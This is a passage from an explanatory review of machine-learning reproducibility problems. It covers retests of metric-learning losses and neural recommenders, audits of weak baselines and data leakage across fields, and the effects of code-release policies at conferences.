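One of the field's standard scores was also nearly useless on one dataset. Normalized Mutual Information (NMI) measures how well clusters of embeddings match the true classes, and Musgrave and colleagues report it on a scale from 0 to 100. They scored untrained networks with random weights. On SOP, GoogleNet got 81.2 and ResNet50 got 80.8, while no untrained network scored above 24 on CUB200 or Cars196. NMI tends to be high when a dataset has very many classes, and SOP has more than a hundred times as many as either of the other two. Without the untrained scores for comparison, an NMI of 90 on SOP would look much more impressive than it was.

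### What happened under equal conditions

Musgrave and colleagues retested 13 losses and tested one of them a second time with a special rule for picking training pairs. They used the same starting network, BN-Inception, for every loss, with the same embedding size and image processing. They tuned the hyperparameters for each loss with 50 rounds of Bayesian search, which uses the results so far to choose the next hyperparameters to try.

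Each round used four-fold cross-validation. They split the training classes into four parts, trained on three, measured accuracy on the fourth, and repeated this until each part had been left out once. Tuning one loss on one dataset therefore took 200 training runs, none of which used the test classes. They then trained ten more times with the best settings and reported the average with a 95% interval. The table gives Precision@1, in percent, for some of the losses, using the concatenated embeddings from the four cross-validation networks.

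| Loss | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network, no further training | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Margin | 2017 | 63.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

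On CUB200, the contrastive loss beat everything published in the following 13 years. Musgrave and colleagues call the progress over time "marginal at best", which is fair for this dataset but less so for the other two, Cars196 and SOP. On Cars196, CosFace beat the contrastive loss by 3.7 points, with intervals of ±0.2 and ±0.4, so the gap isn't due to random seeds. The contrastive loss got 18.2% of the test images wrong and CosFace 14.5%, which is a fifth fewer errors. On SOP, ArcFace beat the contrastive loss by 3.1 points. Some of the newer losses are therefore better on some data, but CosFace's accuracy on Cars196 was less than 5% higher in relative terms, whereas papers had claimed gains of 100%.

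The intervals reflect variation across the ten final runs but not in the hyperparameter search, where another 50 rounds might have found different settings. Musgrave and colleagues also used the same batch size for every loss, which put FastAP at a disadvantage because it depends on large batches. FastAP came last on CUB200 with batches of 32 images but did about as well as the other losses with batches of 256.

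Papers in this field usually explain why their new loss works. Musgrave and colleagues argue that if the gain does not exist, the explanation must be invalid too. For example, the triplet loss scored below the contrastive loss on all three datasets, despite the reasonable-sounding argument for it that one threshold cannot suit every class.

The argument is weaker where a gain survived retesting. CosFace's lead on Cars196 is real, so its designers' explanation could be right, although the lead alone doesn't show this. An explanation can also be mathematically correct about a property of a loss even if that property doesn't improve accuracy.

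### A second team, and a different ranking

Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) ran a similar retest at about the same time, in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*. They trained 14 losses on ResNet50 under fixed conditions, five times each, and also found that the methods performed much more similarly than the literature suggested. On CUB200, most scored between 60% and 63%. They tuned more lightly, with a small search around the values proposed in the original papers. Musgrave and colleagues objected to the light tuning and said that Roth and colleagues had not dealt with test-set feedback.

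The two teams disagree about which losses are best. In Roth and colleagues' retest, the margin loss was one of the two best on average and scored 78.4% on SOP, ahead of ArcFace's 77.7%. In the other retest, the margin loss came last on that dataset.

One likely reason is the way each team picked its training pairs and triplets. Roth and colleagues trained the triplet loss on Cars196 with four rules for picking triplets. It scored 70.6% with random picks and 79.1% with a rule that spreads the picks over near and distant negatives. This 8.5-point gap is more than twice the gap between the contrastive loss and ArcFace in the same study. The triplet loss can therefore be a weak or a strong baseline depending on the rule, and readers can't tell which rule was used from the name of the loss alone.

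Their NMI scores are also hard to reconcile. Roth and colleagues reported an NMI of 58.6 on SOP for a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, well below the 80.8 that Musgrave and colleagues reported for a ResNet50 with random weights. The teams probably computed the score differently, so it is safer to compare NMI values within one study than between the two. Both teams found that the losses perform similarly, but they did not agree on a ranking.

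Roth and colleagues also proposed their own improvement. They suspected that standard training squeezes embeddings into too few directions, discarding information that would help with unfamiliar classes, so they occasionally swapped the positive and negative images during training. With this change, the score for one version of the margin loss rose from 77.7% to 82.4% on Cars196, but only from 77.4% to 77.6% on SOP. They ran their baselines more carefully than most, but they were still testing their own method, so the result needs the same outside check as the ones they had just retested.

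### Recommendation and its simple methods

Recommender systems suggest films, songs or products. In the standard research task, top-n recommendation, a program gets a table of which users have watched, bought or rated which items. For each user, it ranks the items they have not tried and recommends the first n, often ten. Methods that use only this table are called collaborative filtering. Neural networks entered the field in the 2010s and came to dominate its papers, but researchers already had several simpler methods.

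The simplest is to recommend the most popular items to everyone. Nearest-neighbour methods are almost as old as the field. One variant recommends items similar to those the user already has, where two items are similar if the same people chose both. If r_i is the column of the table for item i, with a 1 for each user who chose it and a 0 for everyone else, the similarity of items i and j is

s_ij = (r_i · r_j) / (‖r_i‖ ‖r_j‖ + h)

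The top of the fraction counts the users who chose both items. Suppose four people watched film A, nine watched film B, and three watched both. With h = 0, the similarity is 3/(2 × 3) = 0.5. Two obscure films whose only viewer is the same person get 1/(1 × 1) = 1, which is far too high for a score based on one viewer. Setting h to 6 lowers the first pair's similarity to 0.25 and the second's to 0.14. The shrink term h is a hyperparameter that can matter a good deal, but researchers who use nearest neighbours as a baseline often leave it out.

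Linear models such as SLIM learn the similarities from data. They score an item for a user as a weighted sum over the items the user already has, and fit the weights by regression. Matrix factorization gives each user a short embedding p and each item a short embedding q, and scores the pair by the dot product p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_d q_d. It became a standard technique after the Netflix Prize, a 2006–2009 competition to predict film ratings.

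### Which papers would run

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, tested whether neural recommendation methods had improved on simpler ones. To avoid cherry-picking, they collected every long paper from four conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed a neural method for top-n recommendation, 18 in all. If the code or data was missing, they wrote to the authors and waited 30 days. They were able to run seven of the methods. Simple methods often outperformed six of these, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

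Two years later, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021) published a larger version, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, which added two conferences and more baselines. They found 26 relevant papers and could run the methods from 12. For ten of the other 14, the original authors never replied to them.

"A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research" retested the neural networks from 12 papers, using each paper's original data and scoring method and tuning every baseline with 50 trials of Bayesian search. In eight cases, simple methods such as nearest neighbours did better than the neural network. When linear models and matrix factorization were added to the comparison, only one of the 12 networks clearly beat the older methods, and it did so on just one dataset.

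On balance, 11 of the 12 methods did worse than older ones, though several of the 11 won in some tests. For example, a method called DMF put the right film among its first ten suggestions for 78% of users on a dataset of Amazon film ratings, against 74% for the best older method. Two others did best when the program knew only one thing about each user. None of the 11 had the consistent lead that its paper had claimed.

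Many of the faults resembled those in metric learning. In seven of the 12 cases, the code showed that the authors had used the test data to choose when to stop training, or had reported the best test score from any point in training. Weak baselines spread in recommender systems too. A neural method called CVAE was presented as an advance on an earlier one, CDL, and it did perform better. On the dataset they shared, CVAE recovered 8.1% of the relevant items in its first 50 suggestions and CDL recovered 5.8%, but a nearest-neighbour method that also used the items' descriptions recovered 18.6%.

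Results on some datasets were misleading. On Epinions, a set of product ratings, a memory-based neural method called CMN ranked the right item in its top ten 50% of the time, compared with about 40% for the nearest-neighbour methods. Recommending the most popular items to everyone succeeded 66% of the time, but the original evaluation of CMN did not include this baseline.

Another method, SpectralCF, beat the best baseline by about 50% on film ratings, but only when Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used the training and test sets its authors had shared. Popular films made up far more of that test set than they would in a random split. On new random splits, SpectralCF did slightly worse than the popularity list. The team asked the authors about the split but received no explanation.

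The exception, Mult-VAE, was also the easiest to check, because its code, data splits and random seed were public. On a set of 20 million film ratings, it was better than every method available when it appeared. On ratings from Netflix, the linear model SLIM was slightly ahead on the measure both were tuned for, while Mult-VAE found more of the relevant films.

### One comparison in detail

Neural collaborative filtering (NCF), published in 2017, was the most influential of these methods, and most later papers on neural recommenders used it as a baseline. It replaces the dot product in matrix factorization with a small neural network that learns how to combine user and item embeddings. Its best version, NeuMF, adds the network's output to a weighted form of the dot product.

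Their test used a million film ratings from MovieLens and 1.5 million interactions from the image-sharing site Pinterest. For each user, they hid the last item the user had chosen, mixed it with 100 random items, and had the program rank all 101. The hit rate is the share of users whose hidden item ranked in the top ten. A second measure, NDCG, gives more credit for a higher rank. A hidden item in place r scores 1/log₂(r + 1), so first place scores 1 and third place 0.5. NeuMF beat every baseline in their paper, but they had varied only the number of neighbours in the nearest-neighbour method.

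The table gives hit rates from the 2021 retest. The last row comes from a separate study, *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020), which used the same data splits.

| Method | MovieLens | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.453 | 0.274 |
| Nearest neighbours (by item) | 0.663 | 0.877 |
| SLIM (linear) | 0.716 | 0.868 |
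| Matrix factorization (a version called iALS) | 0.711 | 0.876 |
| NeuMF (neural) | 0.709 | 0.878 |
| Matrix factorization, as tuned by Rendle and colleagues | 0.729 | 0.890 |

On MovieLens, NeuMF scores well above nearest neighbours but below SLIM and iALS. On Pinterest, its hit rate is slightly higher than the other 2021 results in the table, but RP³β, a graph-based relative of nearest neighbours that the table leaves out, did slightly better, with 0.880. Nearest neighbours score higher than NeuMF on NDCG there, with 0.563 against 0.558.

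Most of these gaps are too small to show that the old methods are better. The MovieLens set has about 6,000 users, so SLIM's lead of 0.007 is about 40 users, and iALS's lead is about ten. In their 2019 study, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues measured 0.712 for NeuMF on the same data, which differs from their other figure by more than iALS's lead. They expected results to vary little from run to run, but their tables for NCF give no intervals.

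The results are best read as a draw. That still counts against the 2017 paper, which had claimed a clear improvement, and against its method, which took four hours to train on MovieLens when SLIM took four minutes.

### Why the dot product won

Rendle and colleagues found a larger gap than Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues because they had built a better version of matrix factorization. They kept the 2017 paper's loss and sampling method, so that only the rule for combining embeddings differed, and chose every hyperparameter on a validation set. For NeuMF they used the originally published scores, which were probably too high because the original work had used test-set feedback. Across six embedding sizes and two datasets, the dot product did better in every comparison except one, where a version of NeuMF whose two parts had been pretrained separately had a higher hit rate on MovieLens at the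 largest size.

The 2017 paper had included a form of matrix factorization as a baseline, called GMF, and Rendle and colleagues worked out how it could have failed. GMF scores a user and an item by the weighted sum

w₁p₁q₁ + w₂p₂q₂ + … + w_d p_d q_d

where the network learns the weights w as well as the embeddings. To prevent overfitting, training adds a penalty λ(‖P‖² + ‖Q‖²) that grows with the size of the user embeddings P and the item embeddings Q. There is no penalty on w.

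Halving every number in the embeddings P and Q and multiplying the weights w by four leaves each term of the sum unchanged, since 4 × ½ × ½ = 1, but cuts the penalty to a quarter. Training can repeat this until the penalty is close to zero without changing any recommendation, so the choice of λ has no effect on the solution. The weights don't make the model more expressive, because an ordinary dot product can absorb them into its embeddings. In the original results, GMF did not improve as its embedding dimension grew, as one would expect of a model without a working penalty. GMF looked slightly more general than ordinary matrix factorization, but it may have been a much worse baseline.

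Rendle and colleagues tested how well a neural network learns a dot product, using artificial data where the right answer was a dot product plus some noise. Once the embeddings were reasonably long, the network needed many parameters and a lot of data to learn it accurately. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, including the dot product, but training may not find that approximation, so a network can still do worse than a dot product. The flexibility of neural networks was a natural explanation for NCF's reported gain, and it was as persuasive as it would have been if the gain had been real.

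### Were the retests fair to the new methods?

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the old methods with 50 trials each, but ran 11 of the 12 neural methods at the settings printed in the original papers. This is the reverse of the imbalance they were investigating. They argue that because the data and scoring were the same as in those papers, the published settings should already have been the best the original authors could find. This is reasonable except where the original authors had chosen their stopping point on the test data. In those cases the retest chose it on validation data instead, and the other published settings may have suited the old stopping point better.

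After the 2019 paper appeared, NeuMF's developers responded with a new configuration that had different hyperparameter ranges and small changes to the training procedure. It improved NeuMF's results slightly but did not change the conclusion. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues accept that better settings may exist for all 12 methods, but say their aim was to compare the best reported results with older techniques. Rendle and colleagues also accept that better settings may exist for NeuMF, and add that it might do better on other data.

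These concessions limit what the retests show. The retests are good evidence that the papers had not established an improvement, since the people claiming one were responsible for making the comparison fair. They are much weaker evidence that neural networks can't improve on nearest neighbours, and no evidence about the 14 papers whose methods could not be run.

Even careful retesters can leave a baseline weaker than it could be. In the 2021 study, matrix factorization scored 0.711 on MovieLens after 50 trials of tuning, while Rendle and colleagues got 0.729 with a different version of the method. A later paper that beats the 2021 numbers may therefore still not beat a strong baseline. The metric learning comparison was more even-handed, with 50 rounds of tuning for every loss, but a shared setup can still disadvantage some methods, as FastAP's trouble with small batches shows.

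### From old ratings to working services

All these experiments are offline, meaning that researchers use old records to test whether a program can predict what people did next. The datasets are often small, and some hold only a few hundred thousand interactions, ten years after the Netflix Prize offered 100 million ratings. The 12 papers used 18 different datasets, and their authors rarely explained why they chose them. Preparing the data for DMF's Amazon tests removed at least 80% of the interactions.

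So much freedom makes it easy to find a win that is due to chance. The chance of at least one false alarm was about 19% with four tests of identical programs, and it is about 40% with ten independent accuracy measures.

Even a real gain in offline accuracy may not help users. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite several studies in which more accurate algorithms did not produce recommendations that people thought were better, and they doubt that offline accuracy is a good indicator of business value either. In image recognition or translation, by contrast, they think higher accuracy can often improve a product directly. Ranking 101 items in an offline test, 100 of them random, is also easier than picking ten from a full catalogue.

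The same doubt applies to the retests, which used the same data and measures. They cannot show that a streaming service would do as well with nearest neighbours as with a neural network trained on billions of clicks. Rendle and colleagues likewise limit their advice, preferring the dot product unless the dataset is large or the embeddings are very small. Mult-VAE's one clear win came on 20 million ratings, far more than most of the other papers used, but one case can't show whether size was the reason.

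The amount of computation is easier to judge. A company that scores items with a dot product can use fast search methods to find the best matches among all its items. A learned network can't use these methods, and Rendle and colleagues conclude that it therefore needs too much computation to choose items from a full catalogue in a live service. They don't object to neural networks in general. Many of the strongest ones, including the transformers used for language, end in a dot product, and a service can compute the embeddings with a large network and still combine them with a dot product.

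## Counting across the literature: how common the problems were, and where results held

The retests of metric learning and recommender systems each followed one line of research closely, so they don't show how far to trust a paper that nobody has retested. For that, it helps to know how often similar papers have the same fault, and several teams have tried to count. In an audit, researchers collect many papers, decide what counts as a fault and report the share that have it. With enough papers, they can also look for patterns, such as whether scores rose from year to year or whether the most impressive claims had the weakest evidence.

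Auditors who check only papers with public code, or only well-known papers, may find a different rate of problems than they would in a random sample. The rate also depends on judgement, since two experts may disagree about whether a baseline is weak. And people tend to audit fields they already suspect, so the published rates probably overstate how common these problems are in machine learning as a whole.

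### The early warning from search engines

A decade before the neural-network retests, researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, had evidence that a field can publish many gains without making progress. They had good records to check because, since the 1990s, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) has provided collections of documents and queries, with human judgements of which documents answer which query, and research groups have entered their systems in its tests.

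The usual score is mean average precision. For a query with R relevant documents, average precision is

AP = (1/R) Σ P(k)

where the sum runs over each position k in the ranking that holds a relevant document, and P(k) is the share of the first k documents that are relevant. If a query has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, AP is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. A system's score is the average over all queries.

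Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, collected the TREC scores in papers from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of experiments showed improvements, often statistically significant, but the team found little evidence that search had improved over the decade. The baselines often scored below the median system in the original TREC test.

*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper by the same team from the same year, describes a sample of 108 papers. On ad hoc retrieval, the standard task of answering new queries from a fixed collection, only three papers reported a score above the best original automatic entry. That is a harsh standard because the best of many entries is partly lucky, but the original entrants had worked without hindsight, and later researchers had up to ten years to catch up. Scores did rise on one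 task, finding the key web pages on a topic, so the method could detect progress.

Significant gains can fail to add up if they rely on the same information. Suppose one search method finds extra documents by adding synonyms to the query, and another by adding words from the top results of an initial search. Each may beat a plain search, but the second method may not improve a system that already adds synonyms.

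Ten years later, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, extracting scores from 109 papers that used a TREC collection from 2004. In 36 papers (33%), the baseline scored below the median original entry. In 65 (60%), even the best result scored below RM3, an older method that adds words from the first results to the query, run at its default settings. Six papers beat the best original entry, and the highest score dated from 2009. Some of the papers were about speed or other goals, so a low score was not always a failure.

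The team then added five neural models to a well-tuned version of RM3. Only DRMM improved average precision significantly, from 0.303 to 0.315. In its original paper, DRMM had raised a weaker baseline from 0.255 to 0.279, so about half of the gain remained. The team used a public library's version of each model, which may explain part of the difference.

Lin, a member of the team, had prompted the audit. Based on two papers, he had accused the field of comparing neural methods with weak baselines (Lin, 2018). He withdrew the criticism in *The neural hype, justified!*, published in the same journal's December 2019 issue, citing the progress of the previous months. The audit's rates therefore describe neural search before that progress.

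### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

The highest rate of weak baselines comes from a branch of physics where many researchers have trained neural networks to simulate fluids faster than standard solvers. Simulating a fluid requires solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as velocity and pressure change over space and time. A standard solver divides space into a grid and computes the values step by step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

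McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles from up to April 2023 that compared the speed or cost of a neural method with that of a standard solver. The neural method won in 76 of them. They checked these 76 comparisons against two rules. The methods had to be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver had to be an efficient one for the equation being solved. Without the first rule, a solver on a coarse grid would look many times faster than the same solver on a fine grid. Sixty of the 76 comparisons (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 passed and two were doubtful. Nine of the ten most cited articles failed. The articles that passed tended to report smaller gains.

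They also reran the comparisons from ten of the failing articles with stronger baselines, and the standard solver won in seven. One neural method had been up to 1,000 times faster than a solver on a 64 × 64 grid, but was only seven times faster than a different solver on a 7 × 7 grid. Another went from 24 times faster to ten times slower. The ten were mostly well-known articles on simple problems, so the proportion of losses may not be the same in the other 50. A claim based on a weak baseline is unreliable, but some of these claims would still hold against a stronger one.

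The rate depends partly on expert judgement. McGreivy and Hakim gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. But they marked down 13 articles because they judged the solver much less efficient than the best available, and other specialists might disagree with some of those judgements. They found articles by starting from researchers they knew and following citations, so the ones they missed are probably less cited.

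McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers left out bad news. Methods called physics-informed neural networks are known to be much slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem. In a random sample of 60 articles on these methods, only five (8%) mentioned speed relative to standard solvers in the abstract, compared with 61 (80%) of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of biased reporting, though not proof.

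### Missing comparisons in pruning

Pruning makes a trained network smaller by deleting some of its parameters, the numbers learned during training. Researchers usually train the network, score every parameter (often by its absolute value), delete the lowest-scoring ones and train the rest a little longer. For an input x, the pruned network computes f(x; M ⊙ W), where W holds the parameters, M is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, so a zero in M removes a parameter.

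Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers for *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* but could not tell which method worked best. More than a quarter of the papers made no comparison with an earlier pruning method, and another quarter made only one. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and even the most common pairing of dataset and network appeared in only 22 papers. With so few shared tests, they could not work out how many of the claimed gains were false.

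Researchers also used the same words for different measures. If a network shrinks from 100 million parameters to 25 million, its compression ratio is 4 by the traditional definition, but 0.75, the fraction of parameters removed, by the definition used in many pruning papers. Three papers reported the number of operations per image for AlexNet, a well-known network, as 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion.

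Blalock and colleagues pruned more than 800 networks themselves to see how much such choices matter. They trained two copies of one network with different learning rates, then pruned both by two methods, one that deletes the smallest parameters anywhere in the network and one that deletes the smallest in each layer. When both methods started from the same network, layer-by-layer pruning never beat network-wide pruning. But layer-by-layer pruning of the second network appeared to beat network-wide pruning of the first, even when they measured only the change in accuracy. Metric learning researchers had made the same mistake when they compared results from different starting networks. In one setting, different random seeds gave accuracies of 88% and 61%.

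Some findings held across the literature. Many papers confirmed that pruning can greatly shrink a network with little loss of accuracy, and that many pruning methods beat deleting parameters at random, at least when researchers delete a large share of them. Pruning a network rarely worked better than switching to a better architecture, though. Wang, Qin and colleagues, in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023), were still asking what counts as a fair comparison, and reported that several papers had used severely unsuitable hyperparameters.

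### Data leakage across the sciences

Scientists who apply machine learning in other fields make a different kind of mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews from 17 fields, including medicine, computer security and genomics. The reviewers had found errors in 329 papers, and all 20 reviews reported data leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan sorted into eight types.

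| Type of leakage | What happens |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training data |
| Shared preparation | They fill gaps or rebalance the data before splitting off the test set |
| Shared feature selection | They use the test data to help choose the model's inputs |
| Duplicates | The same record appears in both sets |
| Illegitimate inputs | An input gives away the answer, as blood-pressure drugs do for high blood pressure |
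| Wrong order in time | The model learns from events later than those it has to predict |
| Related records | Both sets contain data from the same people or units |
| Biased test set | The test set leaves out part of the population, such as borderline cases of autism |

Kapoor and Narayanan's total of 329 papers doesn't measure how common errors are, because they were looking for reviews that had found problems. They describe the total as a lower bound. Eleven of the reviews give the number of papers they covered, and together they found errors in 297 of 487, or 61%. The share was 19% in software engineering and 100% in radiology, satellite imaging and computer security, but a field that nobody reviewed because it had few problems would not be in the list. Such totals also change as researchers revisit them. McGreivy and Hakim cite a later version with 22 reviews but only 294 papers.

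Kapoor and Narayanan looked more closely at the prediction of civil wars. They found 12 papers that tested a model on separate data and published complete code and data. Four claimed that complex models such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, did better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted risk factors. All four contained leakage, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no errors in the other eight.

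The first of the four, from 2016, used data with many gaps and filled them with estimates based on the rest of the data. It did this for the training and test sets together, so information could pass from one to the other. Two later papers reused a dataset with the gaps already filled. In one of them, the complex model's lead in AUC over logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01 after correction. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where war broke out than to one where it didn't. The fourth paper used inputs that were proxies for war itself and reached near-perfect accuracy.

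Kapoor and Narayanan needed the code to find these errors, which they say nobody could have found by reading the papers. Most of the 20 reviews relied on the papers alone and so probably missed some cases. Nine of the 12 civil-war papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war, and the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

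### Rebuilding papers from the text alone

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to replicate 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the original code. Raff counted an attempt as a success if it confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims. For large speed-ups, the right order of magnitude was enough, so a measured speed-up of 300 times could confirm a claimed 700. For comparisons with other algorithms, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to match. By these rules, 162 of the attempts (63.5%) succeeded.

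Raff blamed the failures to reproduce the other 93 papers mainly on unclear notation, missing steps and unstated hyperparameters, and rarely suspected that a result was false. A reproducible result can still be misleading, for example if it comes from a comparison with an untuned baseline.

Raff asked the authors for help with 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Of the other 205 papers, Raff reproduced 139 (68%). The replies may have supplied missing details, but they may also have encouraged Raff to keep trying. The success rate did not change significantly with the year of publication, so there is no sign of a recent crisis, though most of the papers came from 2000 or later.

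One person made all these attempts, choosing papers by interest while building a software library that included many well-known algorithms. Lecture notes and other explanations of those algorithms were available, which probably raised the rate. An earlier study by Gundersen and Kjensmo put reproducibility at only 26%, but they defined it by what a paper documented and did not try to reproduce the results.

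Raff found no significant link between whether a paper's code was public and whether its results could be reproduced without that code. Code still matters for reproduction, but researchers often withhold it. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) audited papers from leading computer vision and machine learning conferences. In the largest group, of 2,872 papers, a language model found links to code in 1,962 (68%), but only 1,111 (39%) had working links to training code or had released it. In a group of 2,701, 41% had released code for training or testing. A check on 100 papers suggested that the automatic count was slightly too high. The audit shows how many papers outsiders could try to reproduce, but it doesn't measure how many attempts would succeed.

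### Where the rankings held

Image recognition researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for years, so test-set feedback looked like an obvious danger. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) tested how much harm it had done. They closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and then ran existing models on them.

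Accuracy on the new test sets fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The newest models also dropped the least. If models had adapted to the old images, the newest should have dropped the most, because their designers had the most opportunity to tune against those images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

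ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so the score of a model with 75% accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points (√(0.75 × 0.25 / 50,000)). If researchers picked the best of 1,000 equally good models by test score, that score would be about 0.6 points too high on average. With Nova's 1,000 reviews, picking the best of only 15 variants could inflate the score by about two points. Tuning in many rounds, each guided by the last score, can inflate a score more than a single choice, but the drop on ImageNet was about 20 times the 0.6 points, so selection by test score probably doesn't explain most of it.

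Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for overfitting caused by repeated use of the same test data on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. During a competition, entrants can submit predictions many times and see their scores on a public ranking. The organisers then decide the final ranking with separate test data that they use only once. If entrants had tuned too closely to the public scores, the two rankings would differ. Across more than 100 competitions, Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

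These results don't contradict the retests of metric learning. Recht and colleagues ran finished models on new images, which can reveal overfitting to the original test set but not an unfair comparison between methods. A badly tuned baseline will usually do badly on new images too, so the contrastive loss would have kept its undeserved low rank in such a test.

The Kaggle result also applies less well to scientific research. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an independent organiser prepares a competition's data and hides the final test set, whereas most scientists can see the whole dataset while they build a model. Kaggle's rules would have prevented most of the errors in the civil-war papers.

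### The rates side by side

The audits counted different faults in papers from different years, so a higher rate in one row does not mean that its field is less reliable.

| Field | Sample | Problem | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | Armstrong and colleagues: 108 papers, 1998–2008 | No ad hoc score above the best original TREC entry | All but 3 papers |
| Search engines | Yang and colleagues: 109 papers, mostly 2005–2018 | Baseline below the median original entry | 33% |
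| Pruning | Blalock and colleagues: 81 papers, nearly all since 2010 | No comparison with an earlier pruning method | More than 25% |
| Fluid equations | McGreivy and Hakim: 76 articles claiming a win, 2016–2023 | Weak baseline | 79% |
| 17 scientific fields | Kapoor and Narayanan: 20 reviews, 2012–2022 | Errors, with leakage in every field | 19% to 100% in reviews that give a total |
| Civil-war prediction | Kapoor and Narayanan: 12 papers with code and data | Leakage | 33%, including all 4 that claimed complex models were better |
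| Machine learning, mixed topics | Raff: 255 papers, 1984–2017 | Failed replication from the text alone | 36.5% |
| Computer vision and machine learning | *Let's Strengthen Verifiability*: largest group, 2,872 papers | No training code | 61% |
| Image recognition | Recht and colleagues: existing models on new test sets, 2019 | Ranking changed by test-set feedback | Almost no change in order |
| Kaggle competitions | Roelofs and colleagues: more than 100 competitions | Overfitting to the public ranking | Little evidence of it |

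## Which corrections lasted

In response to the audits and retests, conferences asked authors to release code and fill in checklists, and one opened a track for papers that check earlier work. Other researchers called for more runs, tuned baselines and cleaner test data. Judging whether a correction lasted requires a measurement from before it and another from some years after, and few people have made both. The choice of measurement also matters, because every author could link to working code and still compare against an untuned baseline.

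### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

The best-documented attempt to improve reproducibility took place at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes its three parts: a policy on code, a checklist for authors, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce the results of accepted papers.

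Under the code policy, the organisers expected but did not require authors to release code for experiments with a new algorithm by the final version of an accepted paper. The share of accepted papers with code at that stage rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. ICML, the second-largest conference, also encouraged code in 2019 and reached 67%. Pineau and colleagues concluded that a voluntary policy was enough for the time being.

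Some researchers had objected that their data were confidential, that the software belonged to their employer, or that nobody else could afford to repeat their experiments. Authors from companies often released their code only after the conference had accepted the paper.

Reviewers reported 5,298 times that a submission came with code. They looked at the code in 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315, or about a quarter of the total.

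### Ten years of links to code

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) give the longest before-and-after record. They used a language model to read 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among papers with experiments, the share that mentioned a link to code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both code and public data rose from 11% to 64%.

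Much of this growth started before the conferences had any rules. Papers that shared both code and data began to outnumber papers that shared neither around 2017. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with code grew by 5.0 percentage points a year up to 2018 and by 4.9 points a year from 2019. But if a policy adds 20 points in one year and growth then continues as before, comparing growth rates will miss the jump. The figures from Pineau and colleagues suggest such a jump, so the policy may have had more effect than the growth rates show.

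The share depends heavily on how it is defined. For 2024, *Paper2Code* (2025) found a share of 19.5% at three of the same five conferences, counting only papers whose abstracts link to the code-hosting site GitHub. Coakley and colleagues count a link anywhere in the text, whether or not it works. In language-processing research, *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) checked 430 papers from 2020 to 2023 whose authors had promised to release something. Most links to code worked, but a considerable portion of the promised datasets could not be found.

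Code release may also have passed its peak. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability* audits five machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. The share of papers with code fell at all five in 2025, and had been falling at ICLR and CVPR since 2023. Coakley and colleagues' data stop in 2024, before the general fall, but they also found no growth at ICLR from 2022 on. Code release fell even though papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average. Better papers may be more likely to come with code, so authors can't count on gaining citations by releasing it.

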